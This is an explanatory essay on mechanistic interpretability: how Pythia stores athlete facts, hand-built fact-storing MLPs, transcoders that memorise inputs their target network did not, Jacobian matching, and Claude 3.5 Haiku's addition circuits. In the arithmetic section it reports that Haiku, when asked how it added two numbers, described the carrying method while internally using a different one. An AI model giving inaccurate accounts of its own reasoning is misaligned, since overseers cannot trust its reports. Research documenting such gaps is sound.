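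Anthropic researchers faced a similar choice in the Transformer Circuits Thread with networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. To get a low reconstruction error, they needed either about as many features as images or many features active on each image. They couldn't tell whether they had found true features or clusters of similar images. But digits share strokes, which a network can use to generalise, so needing a very large dictionary isn't a reliable sign of memorisation.

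Nanda and colleagues hadn't tried SAEs on Pythia's lookup. They guessed that an SAE would learn latents for first names, surnames and sports, and that an extremely wide one might also learn a latent for each athlete. LawrenceC agreed that SAEs were probably not a complete solution. He thought a wide enough SAE would find "Michael Jordan", but doubted it could do anything with canary strings, the random codes that people put in datasets to detect whether a model has trained on them.

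LawrenceC calls "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature, while the DeepMind team calls it a microfeature. Both can be right, because the classification depends on what counts as one example. The name identifies a single row in a table with one row per athlete, but it occurs in many sentences of the training text, where recognising it helps predict words about Chicago and the Olympics as well as basketball. A latent for Michael Jordan, unlike one for a canary string, might therefore generalise across sentences while also helping to recall a memorised fact.

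In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and named transcoders as an approach to pursue instead. Transcoders bypass the neurons between two sets of SAE latents, but replacing neurons with latents doesn't create relevant macrofeatures for a task that has none.

### Memorisation with rules of thumb

When a task mixes memorisation with rules of thumb, as English plurals do, even a crude rule can make the lookup table much smaller. Suppose a network has to learn the plurals of 1,000 nouns, of which 20 are irregular. With the rule "add s", it only has to store which 20 nouns are exceptions, which takes about 140 bits, and their plurals. The rule is a macrofeature that one could hope to find inside the network. The exceptions still have to be looked up, and Google DeepMind expects the same limits on interpretation to apply to that lookup.

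One fact can also help to predict another. The researchers imagine points that each have a colour and a shape, neither of which follows from the point's position, but where blue points are nearly always circles and red ones nearly always crosses. If there are 1,000 points, half of them blue, and the shape matches the colour 95% of the time, storing every point's colour and shape takes about 1,290 bits instead of 2,000. Athletes' teams and sports are related in the same way, since anyone who plays for the Lakers plays basketball. Pythia might have stored the team and derived the sport. The ablations on Michael Jordan give little support to this, because different facts mostly depended on different neurons, but single-neuron ablations are hard to interpret when so many neurons contribute.

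The last token of an athlete's name is enough to predict the sport better than base rates do, and the name's cultural origin may also be informative. These hints probably don't account for much of the table. If every name made one sport 50% likely and the other two 25% each, an answer would carry 1.5 bits instead of 1.58, and the table would shrink only from about 2,380 bits to 2,250. The DeepMind team also expects that Pythia does much better than such hints would allow, but did not measure this.

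### Writing the table by hand

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set an MLP's weights directly, without training, so that it stores a table of facts. Each question is represented by a key vector and each possible answer by a value vector. The MLP stores a fact if, given the key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed to store any such table must grow at least in proportion to the number of keys times the logarithm of the number of values. For the athletes, the theoretical minimum is again 2,380 bits, or about 300 parameters of 8 bits each, though a network may not be able to reach it.

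Their MLP turns each key into a short code, which a random matrix expands into a full-length output. The code can be short because random projections mostly preserve which value scores highest, so its length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values. To make every key produce its code, they choose one weight matrix at random and find another by solving a single system of linear equations that covers all the facts. The resulting MLP needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, but about 20 times more than a trained MLP storing the same facts.

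Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, found a simpler recipe that comes within 6 to 10 times of trained MLPs. Each neuron takes two random dot products with the input and multiplies them. The output weights are a sum with one term per fact, as in a Hebbian memory, a classic design that stores pairs by adding up products of keys and values. For an input q, the layer returns

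MLP(q) = (1/F) Σ v_i K(k_i, q)

where F is the number of facts, k_i is a stored key, v_i is its value and K measures how similar the key is to q. Averaged over many random neurons, K is proportional to the square of the ordinary dot product.

The square is enough to solve the problem that motivated hash and lookup. Suppose that Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are both baseball players, that the vectors for the four names are at right angles, and that each full name's vector has length 1. The query is "Michael Jordan":

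| Stored name | Sport | Dot product with query | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | baseball | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tim Jordan | baseball | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With plain dot products, basketball and baseball both get a total of 1, so the totals don't identify the correct sport. Squaring the dot products gives basketball 1 and baseball 0.5. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so its similarities only approximate these squares, and the errors limit how many facts it can hold.

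Every neuron in this layer is random and none represents anything, yet we know exactly how the layer works. Storage can therefore be explained without meaningful intermediate states, although the DeepMind argument might suggest otherwise. But the explanation is the same whatever the facts are, so one still needs the table to know which athlete plays which sport. The formula is also close to that of a transcoder with one latent per fact, where K is the latent's activity and v_i its decoder direction. Such a transcoder would describe the layer's behaviour well, but not the random neurons that produce it.

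It is unknown whether trained language models store facts this way. Garcia and colleagues call their approach constructive rather than mechanistic interpretability, and leave pretrained models for future work. In 2026, other researchers turned the problem into a public challenge to write weights, without gradient descent, that memorise as many random facts as trained weights do. Matching that number wouldn't show that trained networks use the same method. In the organisers' own attempt, the inactive neurons identify the answer, whereas in trained networks the active ones seem to.

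Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the DeepMind work, proposed retraining the lookup layers to change one athlete's sport and seeing which weights move. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish changing the stored fact from adding a new one elsewhere that cancels it out. Dugan and colleagues avoid this problem in small one-layer transformers by replacing the whole MLP with one that stores different facts. The model then gives the new answers, and its loss on unrelated tokens rises by only about 3%. This works because they know that the MLP holds all the relevant facts. Pythia looks up sports across five layers that also do many other things, so it has no separate component for sports that could be replaced.

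## A transcoder that memorises what its target network did not

If a transcoder for Pythia had a latent for Michael Jordan, it would be hard to tell whether that latent matched anything in the network, because nobody knows exactly how Pythia stores facts about athletes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) avoids this problem by using a target simple enough to write in one line. The target applies a rule and stores no examples, yet a transcoder trained to imitate it develops a latent for one particular input, which the target treats like any other. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's first experiments, shared at a lab meeting.

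### Same outputs, different mechanism

The extra latent makes the transcoder mechanistically unfaithful, because the transcoder gets the right output in a different way from its target. Olah compares this to sorting a list. One program can repeatedly pick the smallest remaining number, while another swaps adjacent numbers that are in the wrong order. Both turn (3, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 3), so you can't tell from the result which program ran.

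A transcoder can differ less from its target than one sorting program can from another, because it replaces only one layer and has to reproduce that layer's output before the next layer runs. If two sorting programs had to produce the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same program. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic similarly hoped that varied training text and layer-by-layer targets would keep their transcoders close to the model. But they warned that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function, with large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

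Olah thinks he and others underestimated this problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An accurate, interpretable SAE is a valid account of what a vector contains, even if it is awkward for explaining the next step. An equally accurate transcoder can still mislead people about how the layer works.

*Sparse Transformer* takes nearly the opposite view. It suggests that an SAE can learn convenient but unfaithful latents more easily than a transcoder can, because a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour. Both views can be right, since the transcoder only has to reproduce that behaviour on its training inputs. How much this constrains the transcoder depends on what those inputs are, and Olah's experiment changes them.

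### One repeated input

The target replaces every number in a list with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons for each:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.4, the neuron for positive values outputs 0 and the neuron for negative values outputs 0.4. Each entry has its own pair of neurons, and no entry affects any other.

In the training data, each entry is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the rule, and its latents match the target's neurons almost exactly, with a small residual. Olah penalised the tanh of the latents' activity. Because tanh levels off at 1 as activity grows, this penalty is closer to a count of active latents than the plain sum of activities is. With the plain sum, the transcoders used their spare capacity on duplicate latents and were generally messier.

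Olah then picked the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) and made the input equal to p a fixed fraction of the time. He didn't change the target, which is a formula and can't have learned anything about p. The transcoder, however, acquired a latent of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

He calls this a datapoint feature because it fires on p and writes the whole output for p. Here λ is the steepness of the latent's response, not the weight of the sparsity penalty as in earlier formulas, and b sets its threshold. The dot product p·x is the sum of the first three entries of x. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum on p is 3, so the activity is 3 − 2 = 1 and the latent writes p exactly. If two of the three entries are 1 and the other is 0, the sum is 2 and the latent does not fire. A steeper latent is more selective. With λ = 10 and b = 29, the activity on p is still 1, but the latent fires only when the sum exceeds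 2.9.

On p, the rule needs three active latents and the datapoint feature needs one. A penalty that counted active latents would therefore fall from 3 to 1. Even the plain sum of activities would fall, from 3 to about 1.73, if every decoder direction had length 1. (The datapoint feature would then need an activity of √3 to write p.)

### What the shortcut costs on other inputs

To get this saving, the transcoder must turn off its three ordinary latents on p. If they stayed on, they would add another (1, 1, 1), making the total (2, 2, 2). The latent for a positive first entry starts with encoder direction (1, 0, 0), which gives 1 on p. Rotating it to (1, −1/2, −1/2) gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The latents for the other two positive entries can rotate in the same way, and the latents for negative entries are already off on p.

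The rotated latents now depend on entries that should be irrelevant to them. The table compares the target with a transcoder made of these rotated latents, the unrotated latents for negative entries, and the datapoint feature with λ = 1 and b = 2.

| First three entries | Target's output | Transcoder's output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
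| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 |

On (1, 1, 0), each positive entry reduces the activation of the other's latent, and the datapoint feature isn't active to compensate. On (0, −1, 0), −1 times −1/2 is positive, so the latents for the first and third entries fire although both entries are zero. Training may find a compromise with smaller errors than these hand-picked weights give, but any latent that has to be inactive on p must also depend on the other entries.

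Olah found this arrangement in a transcoder for which p made up 5% of the training data. He chose this level so that memorisation would be marginal. To identify the latents, he compiled a library of ideal parts that contained the target's neurons and a datapoint feature. He recorded what each ideal part and each learned latent contributed to the output over a large sample of inputs, then looked for the few ideal parts that best explained each latent. One latent was a datapoint feature. Three others corresponded to the three entries used in p, but were rotated so that they didn't fire on p.

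The result resembles the "lion" latent, which took over from "starts with L" on a single word, but the lion example was worked out by hand, while ordinary training produced the shortcut here. Someone who knew only the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the target has a detector for p and that it treats its first entry differently depending on the next two.

### Repetition times sparsity pressure

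Olah gives two necessary conditions for a transcoder to memorise an input that its target network didn't. The input has to be repeated in the transcoder's training data, and the training loss has to penalise active latents. Without the penalty, the transcoder would gain nothing by handling the repeated input p with one latent instead of three.

To see how the conditions combine, he needed a measure of memorisation. For each latent, take the vector c that it adds to the output on p. The latent's score is

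m = ReLU(c · p̂ − max(c₁, c₂, c₃))

where p̂ is p scaled to length 1. The score measures how much the latent explains of p as a whole, beyond what it explains of any one of the three entries. For a datapoint feature, c is (1, 1, 1), so the score is 3/√3 − 1 ≈ 0.73. An ordinary latent writes (1, 0, 0), which gives 1/√3 − 1, a negative number that the ReLU turns into 0. A latent that wrote (1, 1, 0) would score about 0.15. Adding up the scores of all the latents gives the total for the transcoder.

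Olah describes this measure as crude. It depends only on what a latent writes on p, so a latent with λ = 1/3 and b = 0 would also score 0.73, even though that latent fires on every input whose first three entries have a positive sum. The measure also requires knowing p in advance. That is easy when the experimenter planted p, but a language model's training text may contain millions of repeated passages.

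When Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose the penalty adds s to the loss for each active latent, and p makes up a fraction r of the data. Memorising p means two fewer latents are active on that fraction of inputs, so the average loss falls by 2sr. This reduction is 0.01 both when s = 0.1 and r = 5% and when s = 0.5 and r = 1%. Memorising p also adds to the loss by causing errors on other inputs, but this increase barely depends on r while r is small. The transcoder memorises p once the reduction exceeds the increase.

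The 5% repetition rate in the toy model doesn't rule out the same effect in language models, even if no single input is that common in their data. Under the rule, p needs only three latents, but a token in a language model can need many more. If the general description of a repeated input took 100 latents, memorising it would take 99 fewer, and a repetition rate of about 0.1% would reduce the average number of active latents by as much as 5% does in the toy model. This isn't a threshold for real transcoders, because the penalty for silencing 100 latents would also be different.

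### Nudging the repeated input

A small change to p can expose a datapoint feature, whereas checking the output on p itself can't, because that output is correct. If the first entry of p falls from 1 to 0.9, the target's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1). The sum of the three entries falls from 3 to 2.9, so the datapoint feature's activity falls from 1 to 0.9 and its output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with all three entries changed instead of only the first.

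The Jacobian records the response to every nudge of this kind. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂y_i/∂x_j, the rate at which output i changes with input j. On the first three coordinates at p, the rows are:

| | Target | Datapoint feature, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The target's block is the identity matrix, so each output depends only on its own input. In the datapoint feature's block, each output depends equally on all three. For other values of λ, every entry in the block is λ. (The rotated latents contribute nothing here if a slightly negative offset keeps them silent close to p as well as on it.)

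Different weights can describe the same mechanism, so comparing the two networks' weights directly can mislead. A ReLU neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 does the same thing as one with input weight 1 and output weight 6, and reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes. A ReLU layer's Jacobian sums the product of output and input weights over the active neurons, so both versions of the neuron contribute 6. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian, taken over many inputs, as a natural standard form of a single layer's weights that also records which neurons are active together.

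### Training the transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the example, the datapoint feature's block differs from the identity by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. The full calculation would take an enormous amount of computation in a real layer. In Pythia 2.8B, one layer's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries (2,560²) for every token.

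A random vector v gives an estimate of the penalty that takes little compute. Multiplying a Jacobian by v gives the change in the output when the input moves a little in the direction of v. Ordinary backpropagation (the method that computes derivatives during training) can find this change without building the whole matrix. The penalty becomes the squared difference between the MLP's and the transcoder's output changes, ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², which has the right value on average, up to a constant.

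We can check the toy example by setting each entry of v to 1 or −1 at random. The squared difference is 12 for the two vectors whose three entries all have the same sign, and 4 for the other six possible vectors. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, which matches the full calculation.

Adding this penalty greatly reduced the memorisation score. In the 5% experiment the datapoint feature disappeared, although the latents for the three entries of p stayed slightly rotated. The penalty works because a single active latent can change the output only along its own decoder direction, while the target can change three outputs independently. The best Jacobian possible with one latent is a block with 1/3 in every position, which gives a penalty of 2. Three latents can reduce the penalty to zero, so with a large enough weight on the Jacobian term, using one latent gives a higher total loss than using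 three.

However, a transcoder can match the target's slopes without matching its mechanism. Olah observed transcoders with latents that had large weights but very negative offsets, which made them steep but barely active. For example, ReLU(10x₁ − 9.99) has a slope of 10 at x₁ = 1 but an activity of only 0.01. If the sparsity penalty is the plain sum of activities, such a latent adds almost nothing to it. A transcoder could then use a datapoint feature to produce nearly all of its output on p and a few steep latents to supply the missing slopes. The tanh penalty helps considerably because it is closer to counting each active latent as a full unit. Olah also suggests penalising each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. For the example latent, this would be 10 if the output weight were 1.

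Superposition may also make a perfect match to the Jacobian undesirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also have to copy the nine weak directions, which are only side effects. He therefore recommends encouraging a closer match without requiring a perfect one.

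It is then unclear how good a match should be. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between transcoders for Gemma 3 4B and the real layers, which could reflect unfaithful latents, blur from superposition or both. The measure is more useful for comparing replacements for the same layer. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, for example, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used a few linear transformations at a time and obtained a closer match than transcoders did.

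### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah sorts complaints about SAEs and transcoders into two broad kinds, those about faithfulness (the transcoder hasn't captured the real mechanism) and those about simplicity (it has captured the mechanism in a needlessly complicated way). Many complaints involve some of each.

For example, a layer might represent an angle as a position on a circle. A transcoder with 360 latents, one for each degree, could describe the layer's behaviour accurately, but anyone studying them would have to work out that all 360 describe a single quantity. Olah thinks failures of this kind make a network harder to understand, but he worries more about failures of faithfulness, because they leave researchers with false beliefs about the network.

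Narrow latents can result from a lack of faithfulness, a lack of simplicity, or neither. The datapoint feature for p is unfaithful, while the latents for single degrees are faithful enough but not simple. If a network had memorised p, a datapoint feature would be the right description, and Olah says transcoders *should* learn one in that case.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this effect in a language model, such as repeating one passage in a transcoder's training data and looking for a datapoint feature. Olah mentions that colleagues were studying how the ideas apply to real models, but he left that work out of his note. A later survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

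Broader evidence suggests that transcoders for language models aren't fully faithful. Ameisen and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, made the same small changes inside an 18-layer model and inside a replacement built from cross-layer transcoders. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries seemed slightly less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the way their replacement handled normalisation caused part of the error, at least in the size of the effects. Memorisation by the transcoder is only one of several possible causes.

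They also found that latents became narrower as the dictionary grew. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and in larger transcoders each latent covered fewer of the prompts. Since the language model was the same throughout, the narrowing must come from the transcoder. This is a problem for simplicity more than for faithfulness, because each latent might still represent a real difference between contexts.

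Testing for datapoint features in a language model is difficult because repetition makes both the model and the transcoder more likely to memorise a text. If a software licence appears thousands of times in web text, and both networks are trained on that sort of text, a latent for the licence could come from memorisation by either one. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's data wouldn't solve this, because an item that the model had memorised might then be too rare for the transcoder to learn.

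A better test would compare two language models that differ only in whether a passage was repeated often enough in training for the model to memorise it. A transcoder for each model would then train on the same text, in which the passage is repeated. If both transcoders developed a latent for the passage, the latent would not be evidence that the model had memorised it. If only one did, the latent would distinguish the two models.

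The closest published results concern cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each of the four inputs is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. One layer computes the two XORs, and the next combines them. Transcoders trained for each layer separately recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder got every output right without activating any latents in the second layer. Its eight working latents formed a lookup table, in which four of them each represented one of the four input combinations that make the expression true.

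Sparsity pressure is again the cause. Once a latent is active, the usual penalty increases little when it writes to more layers. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles the penalty, because the combined length of the decoder directions grows with the square root of their number. Extending an early latent therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another one later. Repetition may matter here too. There are only 16 possible inputs, so if they are equally common, each makes up 6.25% of the data, slightly more than p did in Olah's experiment.

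One commenter asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network disagree, because he cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can be different even if they agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The commenter's narrower standard is mostly sufficient for separating memorisation from generalisation, because that distinction is about unseen inputs.

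The same researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, a real case of repeated text. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the cross-layer transcoder, this looked like pure memorisation, with early latents for individual tokens linked almost directly to the answer. In per-layer transcoders, latents for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with latents for forms of "sell", plus a few connections that might be specific to the licence. The two tools therefore lead to very different accounts of the same prediction.

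The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the model's activity against these latents changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that Gemma uses something general about verbs in both texts, but it doesn't rule out a memorised path to "sell" alongside the general one. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know Gemma's real mechanism, so the cross-layer transcoder could be right and the per-layer transcoders could have added steps the model doesn't take.

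## Adding two numbers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Stored answers and a general skill are hard to tell apart in arithmetic, because anyone who adds on paper uses both. They know by heart that 6 + 9 is 15, and a procedure for carrying extends this to numbers of any length. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, has also memorised the addition table for single digits but uses it differently. According to the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It makes no mistakes that could reveal its method, so the evidence has to come from inside the model.

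### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Because a cross-layer transcoder's latents can write to several MLP layers, each layer's predicted output adds up contributions from its own latents and all earlier ones. If a¹ stands for the activities of the latents that read from layer 1, a² for those that read from layer 2, and so on, the predicted output of layer 3 is

y′₃ = W₁→₃ a¹ + W₂→₃ a² + W₃→₃ a³

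where each matrix W holds the decoder directions from one layer to another. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a tanh penalty like the one in Olah's toy model. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because it shortens explanations. On one analogy about capital cities, a per-layer transcoder gave a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only latents in layer 1. But if the model itself passes through those seven steps, the shorter account is unfaithful, as in the XOR example.

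An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the answer. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' method, the strength of a link is the earlier latent's activity times a weight, and the attention scores and rescaling come from the real model. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct enters the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents across all layers, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

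The Anthropic team then prunes the graph and groups latents with similar roles by hand. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases, including addition, are among these successes.

Ameisen and colleagues also made a graph of how a smaller, 18-layer research model outputs Michael Jordan's sport. The graph contains a layer-1 latent for the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan", along with latents for other celebrities and one that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. The latents for addition are also specific, but each one contributes to many sums.

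### Two routes to 95

The prompt is "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each latent does, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of this form and recorded the latent's activity at the equals sign. They plotted it on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A latent for sums of about 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a latent for particular last digits appears as regularly spaced points. The plot completely describes the latent within this set of prompts.

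The graph has two main routes from the numbers to the answer:

| | Number detected | Combination looked up | Property of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | near 57 | near 36 plus near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | ends in 5 |

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the last digit and a rough estimate are enough to determine the answer. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. Here it is 92, which is 3 too low, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. An estimate of 88 would have led to 85. This method has no need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it. (The full graph is messier and has a third path of intermediate precision.)

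When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same latents as the earlier one. Haiku had learned how people explain addition, but it uses a different method to add.

The latents in the middle column are called lookup-table features. A network like this needs them because of the problem that arose in Pythia with the names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the contributions for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a latent that fired on every sum of 5 would also fire on 1 + 3, 2 + 4 or both.

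A latent for a single pair of digits is easy to build, in the same way as a neuron that fires only on "Michael Jordan". A later latent can take input from the latents for all pairs whose sums end in the same digit. In the fixed weights, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the latents for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and so on.

### Suppressing one route

The graph describes the transcoder, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether Haiku works the same way by intervening in the original model. They changed the contribution of a group of latents to what it would be if each latent had the negative of its usual activity.

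| Latents suppressed | Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| ends in 6 | 98 |
| ends in 9 | 91 |
| ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | spread over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | spread over a wider range |

The first two answers have the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the latents for the numbers' approximate sizes disrupted the estimate of the sum but not the last-digit path. If Haiku had stored "36 + 59 = 95" as a single item, it would be hard to explain why each part of the answer can be disrupted without the other.

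The exact digits are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

The interventions are also fairly crude. Setting a latent to zero often changes too little, so the team uses negative values. They usually report the layer at which an intervention works best. Some effects on later latents follow automatically from how the team intervenes, so the changes in Haiku's answers are the most informative result.

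### One hundred entries or 8,100

A network could store the answer to each of the 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. A table with one entry for each of the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of last digits would be smaller, and would give the last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers of any length. The entry for 6 and 9, in that order, covers 81 of the two-digit sums, since each number can have any of nine tens digits.

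Suppose a model trains on a random tenth of the 8,100 sums. If it stores whole sums, it can't answer the other 7,290. If it instead stores the result for each pair of last digits, it lacks an entry only when the training data includes none of the 81 sums with that pair, which has a probability of about 0.9⁸¹, or 1 in 5,000. The training data therefore has about a 98% chance of including all 100 pairs, which is enough for the model to get the last digit right on every remaining sum.

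Each entry is a memorised fact about digits, since knowing that 6 + 9 ends in 5 doesn't help with 7 + 8. But using that entry on a new sum is still generalisation. LawrenceC and the DeepMind team disagreed about "Michael Jordan" because of the same ambiguity, but for addition we can count how many sums each entry applies to.

The approximate path generalises less widely than the digit table, which covers every pair of digits with 100 entries. A latent for "near 36 plus near 60" covers only one region of the grid, so larger numbers would need more latents.

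None of this proves that Haiku can add pairs it has never seen, because two-digit sums are common in text and nobody held any out of its training. Better evidence comes from cases where the model adds without being given an explicit sum.

### The same latent in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text for places where the 6 + 9 latent was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a column of costs that went from $26,880 to $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues give the increase as $8,970, but these two rows differ by $8,940. Both figures are about 9 thousand, so the latent may be adding the 6 and the 9 in the thousands place.

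The third case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contains five latents also seen in plain arithmetic and two groups of latents about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

Haiku could have memorised that volume 36 came out in 1995, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the digit table matters by replacing the latent for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. Haiku may also remember the citation itself, but not strongly enough to keep the year at 1995. It must have memorised the journal's founding date, because no rule gives it. The prediction therefore combines a fact about one journal with a table entry used for sums of every kind.

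Table entries also contribute to longer calculations. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly predicts 27. The latents for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also help to produce 27 when other latents indicate that a multiplication follows. The researchers don't know how a citation or a column of costs triggers addition in Haiku.

The examples also show how easy it is to misjudge a latent's breadth. From ordinary text alone, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a 6 + 9 latent meant "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 usually came next. They corrected this using the grid of 10,000 sums, but no such grid exists for most of what a language model does.

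### Shattered computation

Anthropic's researchers have themselves criticised the lookup table description. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into very small pieces. They think the table is accurate in some sense but inefficient, and that it misses important structure in the model.

They link the problem to two known faults of sparse dictionaries. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one. In feature absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, and the general latent no longer activates on them, as happened with the lion latent and "starts with L". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. If Haiku has a single operation for adding last digits, 100 separate entries would be an example of feature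 splitting.

Lindsey and colleagues have a geometric structure in mind. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36° apart, with 0 at 0°, then 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The same rule works for all 100 pairs of digits, so a network that used it would not need to look up any answers.

There is good evidence that language models represent numbers in a roughly similar way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found patterns that repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers in the outputs of both attention and MLP layers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and described numbers as lying on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a direction for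 size. In GPT-J, a period of 10 is already visible after the first layer.

The helix has limits as a general description of numbers, since three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different space from two-digit ones. Some periods are also hard to measure. One analysis found the period of 2 in a sample of 360 numbers but not in a sample of 361, although later tests showed that the model uses this period.

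Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as largely compatible, with the circles supplying the last digit and the direction for size supplying the estimate. But some important latents in Haiku, such as those for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description based on repeating patterns. The helix evidence also comes entirely from other models, so it makes a simpler mechanism plausible in Haiku but doesn't show that Haiku uses it.

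### Replacing latents with linear transforms

A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, and its activity only determines how far. Lindsey and colleagues propose parts that can transform the input instead. A sparse mixture of linear transforms computes

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here e_t and b_t are an encoder direction and a threshold, as in a transcoder, and the activation function φ switches transform t on or off. The mixture multiplies the output of φ by U_t V_t x, where x is the input and U_t V_t is a matrix. Writing this matrix as a product of two thin ones reduces the number of parameters and limits its rank, the number of independent directions in its output.

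Rotating a circle is a linear transform, so an architecture like this could add digits without a table of pairs. One transform could switch on when the second number ends in 9 and rotate the first number's last digit by 324°. This would give the right result for all ten possible values of that digit, so ten such transforms would replace 100 lookup latents. The architecture allows this solution, but training might produce a different one.

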